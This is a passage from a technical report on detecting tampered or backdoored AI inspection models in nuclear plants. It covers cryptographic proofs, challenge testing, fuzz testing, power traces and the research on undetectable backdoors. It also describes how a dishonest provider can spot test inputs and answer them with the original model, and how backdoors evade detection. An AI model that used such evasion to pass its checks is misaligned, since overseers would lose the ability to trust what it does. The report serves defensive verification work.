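For a small image network that detects deepfakes, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that generating a proof takes about 15 seconds per image on a computing cluster and checking it takes less than a second. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a system that can prove the outputs of larger networks, including ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and RetinaNet, which draws boxes around objects much as EPRI's model for dissimilar metal welds does. However, ZKTorch uses pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's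 list of methods to look for. Proof systems built on hash functions avoid that problem.

Suppose a reactor head has 78 penetrations and each yields 1,000 images. At 15 seconds per image, proving every result would take about 13.5 days on one cluster. Proving a random 1 percent would take a little over three hours, and the utility could choose the images after the supplier had handed over all its results.

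Sampling would probably expose a supplier that had used a cheaper model throughout, if its results often differed from the approved model's. It would be much less likely to catch a model altered to ignore one type of crack. If such a crack appeared in five images, a 1 percent sample would have about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. The approved model would give the same answers on the other images, so the supplier could prove those answers honestly.

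*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster method. The supplier commits to the model's internal values as it runs and then reveals a few of them for checking. The approach assumes that models which behave differently also have measurably different internal values, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains. The timings for a language model with 7 billion parameters show how much this assumption saves:

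| Method and network | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof, small image network (*Towards Trustworthy AI*) | About 15 s per image | Under 1 s |
| Full proof, Llama-2-7B (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | 388.3 s | 2.36 s |
| Lightweight proof, Llama-2-7B (same source) | About 6 ms | 12 ms |

The assumption is probably weakest in the cases that matter most for inspection. For example, a model altered to miss one rare kind of crack may have almost the same internal values as the approved version on all other data.

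Full proofs may soon be fast enough to make such shortcuts unnecessary. Xia and colleagues list a system from Attestable that uses a single H100 GPU to prove 53 tokens (short pieces of text) a second from a language model with 31 billion parameters. If similar methods work as well for image networks, a supplier could prove every result before an outage ends.

### An isolated laptop and a cloud service

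Hashing the whole system drive from a separate computer is the best starting point for an isolated inspection laptop. A utility with a reference copy can also reinstall the approved drive image before each outage, which removes any changes to the stored files since the last outage. Attestation is most useful when a contractor keeps the laptop between outages, because it lets the utility check what the computer loaded each time it started. Zero-knowledge proofs add little if the utility already holds the files.

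The utility can also run the recorded ultrasonic data through its reference copy on a second computer and compare the results. This would reveal a substituted model even if someone had since restored the original files, as long as the substitution affected the results and the utility had kept the raw data. Small rounding differences between the two computers are normal. Forcing different machines to give identical results is possible but slow. *FlashProve-Next* cites a slowdown of 58 to 98 percent for one such system. For inspection, it would be simpler to allow a small difference in the scores and investigate every region that only one computer flagged.

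With a cloud service, the utility can't read the drive, so it can't independently check a hash the vendor reports. Attestation from a trusted execution environment is the most practical option today, if the qualification body has recorded the expected value and the utility requests a fresh report for each session. A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret could add zero-knowledge proofs for selected data, or deposit a reference copy with the qualification body, which could then repeat the analysis. If the vendor refuses all of these, the utility can judge the service only by its outputs.

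## Can a changed algorithm be recognised from its answers?

Plant staff who can't inspect an algorithm's files can still submit data to it and compare its answers with those of the approved version, a method called black-box testing. One unexplained difference shows that something has changed. Matching answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an altered algorithm may differ only on data that nobody submitted.

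### The Idaho proposals

Two short publications from Idaho National Laboratory propose ways to verify AI algorithms in nuclear work. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust* (Schanfein and Rynes, 2022) covers safeguards, the checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency receives data remotely from surveillance and measurement systems, and AI may process more of it in future. An attacker could manipulate that data. Schanfein and Rynes propose testing the algorithm's decision-making with "a simple programming method" so that users can confirm over time that the data is authentic. The abstract does not give the method's steps or any results.

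The subtitle of *AI/ML Lock and Key* (2024), "A Methodology to Verify Unaltered AI/ML Algorithms", describes exactly the problem of an inspection model. The paper, by Shaw Wen of the same laboratory, takes up one page of the conference proceedings, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS) contents list, *Pacific Basin Nuclear Conference 2024* (2024). The talk had a seven-minute slot (ANS's *Lightning Talks*). The conference record gives the aim but no method, so the case for black-box testing has to rest on its mathematics and on experiments elsewhere.

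### How many challenges are enough?

The expected answers in a challenge set come from running its recordings through the reference copy. Suppose an altered model gives a different answer on a fraction *e* of inputs drawn in the same way as the challenges. A single challenge then has a chance of 1 − *e* of revealing nothing. If the challenges are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* challenges exposes the change is

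1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

For small values of *e*, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*e* challenges.

| Share of inputs with a different answer | Challenges for a 95% chance | Challenges for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a perfect score in a qualification trial, but challenges are much easier to obtain than trial flaws, whose size and position somebody must know. Any recording can serve as a challenge, even if nobody knows whether it contains a crack, because it needs only the approved version's answer. Each region of a recording also gets its own answer, so one file contains many challenges, although neighbouring regions are too alike to count as independent.

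If 300 randomly drawn challenges all produce the expected answers, the checker can be 95 percent confident that the two versions disagree on less than 1 percent of inputs drawn the same way. The disagreements could still fall on the few inputs that matter most to the inspection. In EPRI's reactor-head example, only a quarter of an inch in four miles of data may need a closer look, which is about one part in a million. If a model were wrong only on that quarter of an inch, a checker drawing challenges at random from the same data would need about three million of them to be 95 percent confident of detecting the error.

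A checker can use far fewer challenges by including more flaws in the set. If half the challenges contain cracks, and one crack in 20 is of a kind the altered model misses, *e* is 2.5 percent and 119 challenges are enough. But if the set contains no cracks of that kind, *e* is zero and no number of challenges will expose the change. The same is true of a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the set.

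### Challenges near the threshold

Some recordings make much better challenges than others. In the earlier invented example, where a flaw scores 2 on average for every millimetre of depth, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 changes the answer only for recordings that score between 3 and 4.

| Challenge | Chance that the answer changes | Challenges for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged metal | 0.13% | About 2,270 |
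| 1 mm flaw | 14% | 21 |
| 1.75 mm flaw | 38% | 7 |
| 4 mm flaw | 0.003% | About 95,000 |

A deep flaw is therefore a poor challenge, even though finding deep flaws matters most for safety.

The checker can choose recordings even more precisely, because a frozen model gives each one a fixed score. A recording with an approved score of 3.1 loses its flag if someone raises the threshold above 3.1. A series of recordings with scores of 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and so on would show roughly where the new threshold lies. Recordings that score just under 3 would reveal a lowered threshold. Recordings near the threshold are also useful for detecting changed weights, since a small shift in the score is enough to change the answer.

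### Scores and flags

A changed algorithm is easier to recognise from its raw scores than from its flags. Retraining usually changes many weights, so most scores move a little even when the flags stay the same. If a recording's score falls from 5.00 to 4.95 and the model flags it both times, a checker needs to see the scores to detect the change from that one challenge.

The checker still needs flags as well as scores, because changing only the threshold leaves every score the same. Analysts can work with flags alone, so a plant may have to ask the supplier to include scores in the report.

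### Why a match may not be exact

Computers running the same unaltered algorithm can give slightly different answers because they keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer rounded every result to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to verify networks despite these errors, notes that even repeated runs on one graphics processor can differ slightly.

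Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, looked for the causes by running language models on Nvidia processors. The results matched in every bit, even across separate cards of the same model, when the processor model, software, number format and number of inputs processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Major library updates shifted the network's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

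A checker therefore has two options. On a fixed setup, it is possible to run the model again and demand exact equality, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. If the setups differ, the checker has to allow a tolerance. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI processors from different makers, treats two outputs *a* and *b* as equivalent if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |*b*|

For a score of 3, this tolerance allows a difference of 0.0008. A recording with an approved score of 3.0005 could lose its flag even on a computer running the approved algorithm, so a challenge's score should be close to the threshold but differ from it by more than the tolerance. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking which language model an online service is running, similarly keeps only questions to which the genuine model gives stable answers.

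If a plant can arrange it, requiring identical answers is better than allowing a tolerance, because a tolerance wide enough to cover a major library update could also hide a light retraining. The ML Box is a dedicated device, so a qualification body could keep a second unit, with the same processor and software, as its reference copy. Any difference between the two units' answers would then need an explanation. Cankaya argues that rounding errors can identify the hardware and software that produced a result, so an exact match would also be evidence that nobody had updated a library.

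### Secret and fresh challenges

A supplier that knew the challenges could make its algorithm give the expected answers to them, whatever it did with other data. The challenges should therefore stay secret until the test. Once they have passed through a computer that the supplier controls, they can no longer be assumed secret, because the computer may have kept a copy. A checker with a reference copy of the approved algorithm can make new challenges at any time. Without one, the checker could prepare a large stock during qualification, when the approved version is available. For example, 6,000 challenges would be enough for 20 tests of 300 each.

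Keeping the challenges secret is not enough if they look unusual, because someone could recognise them as a test. *VerIDeep* (2018), which introduced "sensitive samples", images designed so that a model's output changes if anyone alters its weights, recommended for this reason that they resemble natural inputs. Later methods aimed for images near the boundary between two classes. *PublicCheck* (2022) reported that two such images exposed 98 percent of altered models on one data set, while two randomly chosen training images exposed fewer than 10 percent.

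Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, found a serious weakness in this approach. They tested five methods on 270 altered image classifiers, with alterations that included retraining, backdoors, compression and changes to single bits. The alterations changed the label of an ordinary image about 7 percent of the time and that of a specially designed image 13 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the method. But the designed images also had unusual statistical features. A dishonest provider that knew the method could recognise 96 to 100 percent of them and answer those with a saved copy of the original model.

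Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many images a checker would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least ten changed labels. The checker would need 221 ordinary images, but at least 2,589 designed images if the provider knew the method. Fewer designed images than ordinary ones were needed in only a few cases, when the provider had prepared for a different method. In the best of these cases, 66 designed images were enough.

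Part of the problem is unavoidable. Suppose designed images change label more often than ordinary ones by a margin Δ. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible detector then has a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on designed and ordinary images, of at least

(1 + Δ) / 2

For the most sensitive of the five methods, Δ is about 0.42, so the balanced accuracy is at least 71 percent. The researchers also tried to design images that were harder to recognise, but these changed label 7.2 percent of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images did.

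This weakens the case for challenges near the threshold but doesn't defeat it. Ultrasonic data naturally contain borderline signals, such as echoes from weld interfaces and very small flaws. A checker could submit real recordings of these signals inside complete files of ordinary data. They would probably be harder to recognise as tests than artificial images, although a file with too many borderline signals would still stand out. No one appears to have tried this on an inspection model.

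The figure of 221 ordinary images may also be too low for inspections, because the 7 percent rate is an average over many kinds of alteration, some of them drastic. A model altered to ignore one kind of crack might give different answers on a far smaller share of inputs.

Language models are harder to check in one respect, because the same question can produce different answers each time. The method in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could still detect, with a few hundred requests, a service that had substituted another model for 10 percent of its output. It raised no false alarms on 26 services that had made no substitution. A frozen inspection model should need fewer challenges to reveal a substitution on that scale, because its answers don't vary at random.

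### Tests of radiation detectors

The closest nuclear experiments come from arms control. Inspectors who verify a treaty may need to measure radiation from another country's warheads. The host country has reason to cheat and may hold the measuring equipment. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, the host stored the inspectors' equipment between visits and could partly dismantle it.

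Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, adapted a method from software testing. Fuzz testing, which dates from the late 1980s, feeds random inputs to a program to see whether it crashes. Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs and compares their outputs. The researchers combined them to test a radiation detector together with its software:

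1. The inspector runs the trusted detector on a secret sequence of random settings and stores the results as a baseline.
2. The host takes custody of the equipment, and may or may not tamper with it.
3. The inspector and host make the treaty measurements together.
4. The inspector takes the equipment back, repeats the same secret sequence and compares the results with the baseline.

The host must have no chance to undo any tampering between steps 3 and 4. The inspector can also repeat the sequence before the treaty measurements, in case malicious software deletes itself afterwards.

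The detector was a block of sodium iodide, which gives off light when gamma rays strike it. It recorded a spectrum, a count of gamma rays in each of 1,024 energy channels. Each sequence had 100 measurements, each 30 seconds long, of a small caesium source, with random values for settings such as the detector's gain.

Radioactive decay is random, so two honest spectra are never identical. The researchers compared the counts *p* and *p*′ in each channel with the formula

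χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′)

where *J* is the number of channels. The result is close to 1 if the spectra differ only by chance. Longer measurements make real differences easier to see. A rise from 100 counts to 110 adds about 0.5 to the sum, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 adds about 4.8.

The researchers tried two kinds of tampering. One altered the data only during a certain period, and the other reacted to the number of gamma rays the detector counted. Neither changed the measurement program's own files, so hashing those files would not have revealed the tampering.

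| Tampering | Alarm level | Unaltered system | Altered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active during a certain period | 2 | All 100 results below the level | 38 of 100 above it |
| Reacts to the count | 4 | Nearly all below the level | 70 of 100 above it |

The method clearly detected both, but the researchers chose the alarm levels partly to suit the data. They needed the higher level in the second test, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its surroundings. Even at that level, the first measurement on the unaltered system gave a false alarm. Two experiments on one detector are too few to establish a false alarm rate. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of measurements, so a real inspection would need a stricter alarm rule for long sequences.

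The tests succeeded because the random settings happened to activate the tampering. The first kind of tampering was active for one hour, and the inspector's sequence set the system clock to random times within a three-hour range. About a third of the measurements fell in that hour, so eight measurements would have given a 95 percent chance of at least one falling in it. If the inspector had to search a whole year for one hour, reaching the same chance would take about 26,000 measurements, or nine days of continuous testing.

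Vavrek and colleagues point out that a test with a caesium source would miss malicious software that reacts only to weapons material. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during official tests and polluted more on the road. Inspectors could test with uranium and plutonium sources, but these are harder to handle.

The method also works less well when the equipment reveals little. Some treaty instruments output only one to six bits to protect secrets about the weapon. An inspection model that reports only "flag" or "no flag" reveals similarly little.

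### Comparison with a reference detector

If an inspector thinks of a new test after the equipment has left the laboratory, it is too late to record a trusted baseline for that test on the same detector. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares the detector under test with a reference copy that has never left trusted custody.

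The team used three sodium iodide detectors, two made by Harshaw and one by Bicron. One of the Harshaw detectors dates from 1985 or earlier. The detectors differed in how sharply they could separate energies, so the team first calibrated each one against a source with known energies. The tampering was active on one day of the week and raised the counts by about half.

When the team compared a detector with its own baseline, a fixed alarm level separated the altered results from the unaltered ones. A single alarm level would not have worked for comparisons between different detectors. Unaltered results, which would ideally be close to 1, mostly ranged from about 3 to 15, and they varied with the pulse width setting along a curve whose shape differed from one pair of detectors to another.

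The tampering was still visible when the researchers plotted the results against pulse width, because the altered measurements stood clearly above the curve. They were hard to pick out when plotted in the order of measurement. The method worked between detectors from different makers, whether the reference copy was the sharper or the less sharp detector.

These results are encouraging but preliminary. The researchers judged them by eye and gave no detection rate. They also tested a much larger change than the 10 percent increase in the earlier study, and a smaller one might be indistinguishable from the normal differences between detectors. Damage or ageing could also look much like tampering, so an unusual result is not enough to identify the cause.

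### From radiation detectors to ultrasonic models

An ultrasonic model is easier to check than a radiation detector if the checker submits stored recordings. The recordings never change, so an unaltered model's answers vary only because of rounding. The reference copy can also contain exactly the same files as the approved version, whereas no two detectors are exactly alike.

The most useful lesson is to vary more than the obvious input. A challenge set for an inspection model could vary the signal strength, the file's date, the component's name and the computer's clock, as well as the flaws. Some of these should have no effect on the answer, but altered software might depend on them. The values can even be unrealistic, because the installed algorithm only has to give the same answer as the approved version, whether or not that answer is right. A plant should also run some challenges with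 the clock set to the dates of the outage, since those are the dates that matter to a saboteur.

The same timing applies here. If a contractor brings the inspection computer to the plant, the utility should run challenges just before the official analysis and again just after it, before the contractor takes the computer back.

Stored recordings don't test the probe or the instrument that records the signals. To test those too, staff could scan a test block with known flaws and compare the results with an earlier scan. The probe's position and its contact with the metal would vary a little each time, so staff would need a statistical comparison like the one for detectors. If the results differed, staff could run the new recording through the reference copy. This would suggest a problem with the algorithm if the two copies disagreed, and with the equipment if they agreed.

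The detection rates do not carry over, because they depend on the tampering and the random settings in each experiment. A similar study with an ultrasonic model would be fairly simple. Researchers could alter a copy in several ways and count the challenges needed to expose each change.

### Power consumption

A processor's power consumption depends on the numbers it is processing, so a model with different weights should produce a different power trace even when it gives the same answer. A checker might therefore detect a model that ignores one kind of crack, even if the checker has no recording of such a crack.

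Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, tested this on a microcontroller, a very small computer on a single chip. It ran four small neural networks for recognising images or spoken words. Their method has four steps:

1. In a trusted setting, run the approved model 500 times on one fixed input and record the power consumption each time.
2. Filter out noise, pick one recording at random as a template, and calculate how closely each of the other 499 matches it.
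3. Later, run the same input at least five times on the device in use, and compare those recordings with the template.
4. Use a statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, to judge whether the new matches are worse than the old ones by more than chance would explain.

The Mann–Whitney test puts all the values in order and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. It doesn't require the values to follow a normal distribution.

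Paul and Zuzak made 1,200 altered models, using backdoors, retraining on false labels and changes to a few stored values. With five runs, the method detected all of them and raised no false alarms in 400 tests of unaltered models. In a separate experiment, it detected changes to a single bit.

With three runs, the method did much worse. It caught 9 to 84 percent of altered models, depending on the network and the alteration, and wrongly flagged 26 to 77 percent of unaltered ones. These false alarms raise a doubt about the method, because the researchers had set a threshold so strict that a sound test should almost never flag an unaltered model, however few runs it uses. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the perfect score. Even if that score is accurate, 400 tests without a false alarm show only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.7 percent, at 95 percent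 confidence.

The method would also be harder to apply to an inspection computer such as the ML Box. The microcontroller ran one program at a time, while an inspection computer would probably run an operating system and other software that add noise. Each device needs its own template, which someone has to record while the model is known to be genuine. A fault or a change in temperature could cause an alarm, and the method can't distinguish these from tampering. A raised threshold might not cause an alarm, because it affects only one comparison after the network has finished its calculation.

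Paul and Zuzak note that their method doesn't work with current cloud services, because customers can't measure the power consumption of a remote processor. A plant that uses a closed cloud service can therefore check the algorithm only by sending it challenges.

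## Can tampering that came before approval be found?

If someone corrupted the model before its qualification trial, hashes and challenge sets will show a match, because the approved version is the corrupted one. The plant has no good copy to compare it with, so it must either find the tampering by examining the model or limit the harm without finding it.

The tampering may create a backdoor, which needs a trigger, or a blind spot, which makes the model miss one natural kind of crack every time. Someone can cause either by poisoning the training data, which means corrupting examples or labels so that the model learns the wrong thing. A dishonest developer could also interfere with the training software or the finished weights.

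Cracks don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so an attacker would have to add it to the ultrasonic recording, which requires access to the equipment or the data during the outage. A blind spot needs no further action after training, but it is easier to find. A blind trial can include the kind of cracks the model misses, while trial data will almost never contain an attacker's trigger.

### What "undetectable" means

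Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test, under standard assumptions in cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for classifiers that an outside company trains for a customer. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company that trained it secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

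Honest training produces a classifier *h* that labels each input +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a classifier *g* and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which

*g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A tester with query access can submit inputs and see the answers, while one with full access can also read the architecture, weights and training data.

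| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Full | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems on general lattices are hard |
| Full | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

The query-access theorem is the broadest. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so both would get the same score in any qualification trial. A trigger is like a digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the model. An auditor with full access might notice an unexplained component, even without being able to activate it.

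The full-access theorems cover much simpler networks than those used in inspection. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer's weights are random numbers that never change, and training sets only the output weights:

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)))

Here *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and *w*ᵢ comes from training. A random ReLU network replaces the cosine with a function that sets negative values to zero. In the Fourier case, the developer runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the data and training code would find nothing wrong.

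### The assumptions after 2026

Nobody has proved any of the three assumptions, and AI overturned several related beliefs in 2026. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, cannot exist if P equals NP. If P equals NP, a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether the two are equal was still an open question in late November, according to *Les regards se tournent vers P vs NP* (Imperatrice, 2026).

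*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports a refutation of a stronger conjecture, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. One-way functions could still exist, because they only need to resist polynomial-time methods, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, a method that takes 2^√*n* steps is faster than exponential but still needs about 10^30 steps when *n* = 10,000.

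The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some internet cryptography don't undermine the query-access theorem, because it doesn't depend on a particular signature scheme. Any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme. Anthropic adds that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The backdoor theorem for random Fourier features relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make software more efficient, while generic lattices do not. Anthropic's new attack applies to structured lattices and needs a large quantum computer. The backdoor theorem assumes only that problems on generic lattices are hard. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on cryptosystems built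 on generic lattices, and that other results in the same collection strengthen their theoretical foundation.

A quantum attack on a related puzzle, the dihedral coset problem, could have threatened generic lattices too. It appears to have failed, according to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

The theorem for ReLU networks depends on how hard it is to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Researchers link this to the planted clique problem. In that problem, any two of *n* people know each other with probability one half, and someone secretly adds a group of *k* people who all know one another. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding the group when *k* is much smaller than √*n*.

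The theorems are therefore about as secure as they were in 2022. But they describe how the difficulty of finding a backdoor grows with size, so they don't show how hard it would be to find one in a particular network.

### Less skilled tampering

The theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable. An inspection network usually has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their full-access results a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive this kind of training. They also suggest that existing statistical methods could probably detect backdoors made by poisoning data, because these leave traces.

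The theorems do not cover blind spots. A backdoor can be undetectable only if the inputs that trigger it are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If a model misses a kind of crack that really occurs, someone with enough examples of that crack can find the fault by testing.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result for attackers who can corrupt only the labels of training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model a hidden trigger rule from labelled examples, anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Suppose the backdoored model fails to react to a fraction *ε*₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a fraction *ε*₀ of other inputs. The defender's copy of the rule then has an error rate of at most

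max(*ε*₀, *ε*₁)

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When a rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When a rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither did better than chance. For three published attacks, average accuracy was 79 to 90 percent for the attacker and 80 to 88 percent for the defender.

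The defender needs examples of the trigger, which a plant doesn't have before an incident. Some methods search for likely triggers using only the model. In Kaneko's tests, examples from one such search were as useful as correctly labelled ones when the trigger consisted of one or two pieces of text, but when it consisted of ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has one.

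The result covers an outsider who slips false labels into a supplier's data, but not a dishonest supplier, who could also alter the weights or the random numbers.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest public test of practical detectors was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The programme uses "trojan" to mean a deliberately planted backdoor.

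Research teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on models that the research teams could not see. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The detectors examined finished models, because many organisations buy models without seeing how the supplier trained them. Nuclear plants often buy models this way. A second phase, from 2022, added more kinds of AI and attempts to remove trojans.

Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the checker has a set of reference models, but is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

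An inspection network is small by current standards, which makes it better suited to weight analysis. But the qualification body would probably have to train its own reference models, some clean and some deliberately corrupted, and ultrasonic data for training them is scarce. Either approach would normally need the unencrypted weights, which a supplier may not want to share.

Reese and colleagues found that detectors often failed when moved from one kind of AI to another, such as from images to language, and that adapting them took significant work. The programme covered image classification, object detection, language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It did not cover ultrasonic inspection, and there appears to be no published test of a backdoor detector on ultrasonic or other NDE data. Ultrasonic records resemble images, so detectors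 built for image models are a reasonable starting point, but their success rates may not hold for ultrasonic data.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. An inspection model could similarly learn to recognise cracks by the background noise of the test block that supplied most of them. A detector might flag such a model even though nobody had tampered with it. The warning would still be useful, and a qualification body would have good reason to investigate whether or not the weakness was planted.

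The final report's executive summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Hoque and colleagues' tests on image classifiers can't supply them, because they relied on having the unaltered original. A regulator would need both rates to interpret a result. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of corrupted models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones:

| Share of models that are corrupted | Chance that a flagged model is corrupted | Chance that a cleared model is corrupted |
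|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

If tampering is rare, most alarms will be false even with this fairly good detector. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer examination before anyone concludes that there was sabotage. The error rates would also have to come from tests on the kind of tampering the regulator fears, since a detector may catch 90 percent of crude backdoors and none of the sophisticated ones.

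Correctly detecting a trojan still leaves the plant without a usable model. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a trojan without damaging the model's normal performance. They recommend combining safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin and monitoring during use.

### Controlling the training data

Developers can avoid depending on detectors by keeping bad data out of training. This is more practical for inspection than for most AI, because the data sets are small. If a developer has 10,000 labelled images, an expert who spends a minute on each can review them all in about 167 hours.

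Reviewing every label is much better than reviewing a sample. If 10 of the 10,000 labels are false, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26 percent chance of including any of them. The reviewers also need evidence of what was in the metal, such as manufacturing records for a test piece or the results of cutting up a retired component, because an image alone may not show whether a faint echo came from a crack. For virtual flaws, they have to check the software that inserted the signals.

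Developers often save time by starting from a network that someone else has trained on public images. Reese and colleagues note that trojans can enter through such networks, so the audit should include any that the developer used.

Data control assumes that the corruption enters through the data and that reviewers can recognise it. The theorem for random Fourier features shows that this assumption can fail in principle, since the training data are clean and only the random numbers are corrupted. Data control is therefore worthwhile against an outsider with access only to the data, but not enough against a dishonest developer.

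### Retraining by an independent party

An independent party could train the model from scratch on the audited data and submit its own version for qualification. The plant would then never use the supplier's weights, so tampering with those weights or with the supplier's training computers would have no effect. Retraining before the qualification trial would avoid paying for a second trial.

The independent party must also control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this when a developer has to prove that it trained a model correctly. The customer can supply the numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. An independent party that runs the training itself can generate its own numbers.

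Retraining works only if the data, the architecture and the training code are sound. If the audit missed a set of false labels, the new model would learn from them too. The problem is worse if the supplier provides expertise as well as computing power, because it then chooses the data and writes the code. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case, which is the usual one in inspection, to future work. A supplier may also refuse to give its data to anyone, since its recordings of real flaws may be its main commercial asset.

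Training the supplier's model a little further would be a cheaper way to try to disrupt a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any neural network, there is another of similar size that gives identical answers and doesn't change under standard further training. The extra training could also harm a model that has no backdoor, and the result would need to be qualified as a new version.

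### Two algorithms from unrelated developers

A plant could run two qualified models on the same data and have an analyst review every region that either one flags. If a backdoor or blind spot makes one model miss a crack, the other can still find it, so an attacker would have to corrupt both.

The benefit against ordinary errors depends on how often the models miss the same flaws. If they miss fractions *q*₁ and *q*₂ of all flaws, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is

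*q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Suppose two models each miss 5 percent of flaws. Together they miss 0.25 percent if their errors are independent, 1.7 percent if the correlation is 0.3, and the full 5 percent if they always miss the same flaws. Some correlation is likely, because a crack with a faint echo behind weld metal is hard for any model to detect.

If someone has tampered with one model so that it never detects a certain kind of crack, the plant relies entirely on the other model for that kind. If the other model has a 5 percent miss rate for those cracks, it would still find 95 percent of them, while the corrupted model alone would find none.

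The main weakness is that two competitors may have built their models from the same material. Recordings of real flaws come from a small number of retired components and test pieces, so both may well have trained on the same ones. They may also have used the same public neural network or the same software for virtual flaws. If something they share is corrupted, both models could miss the same flaws. To check for overlap, the plant would have to ask each developer for a list of the data, networks and software it used, and compare the lists.

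Using models from two suppliers is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works against both backdoors and blind spots and doesn't require either supplier to reveal its weights. The second model must also be qualified. The analyst has only a little more to read. If each model flags 3 percent of the data, the analyst reviews at most 6 percent.

### Checks based on physics

A conventional program could look for crack echoes using geometry alone. Suppose a transmitter and receiver are a distance 2*s* apart, sound travels at speed *c*, and the tip of a crack is at depth *d*. As the pair moves sideways past the tip, at a distance *y* from it, the echo arrives after a time

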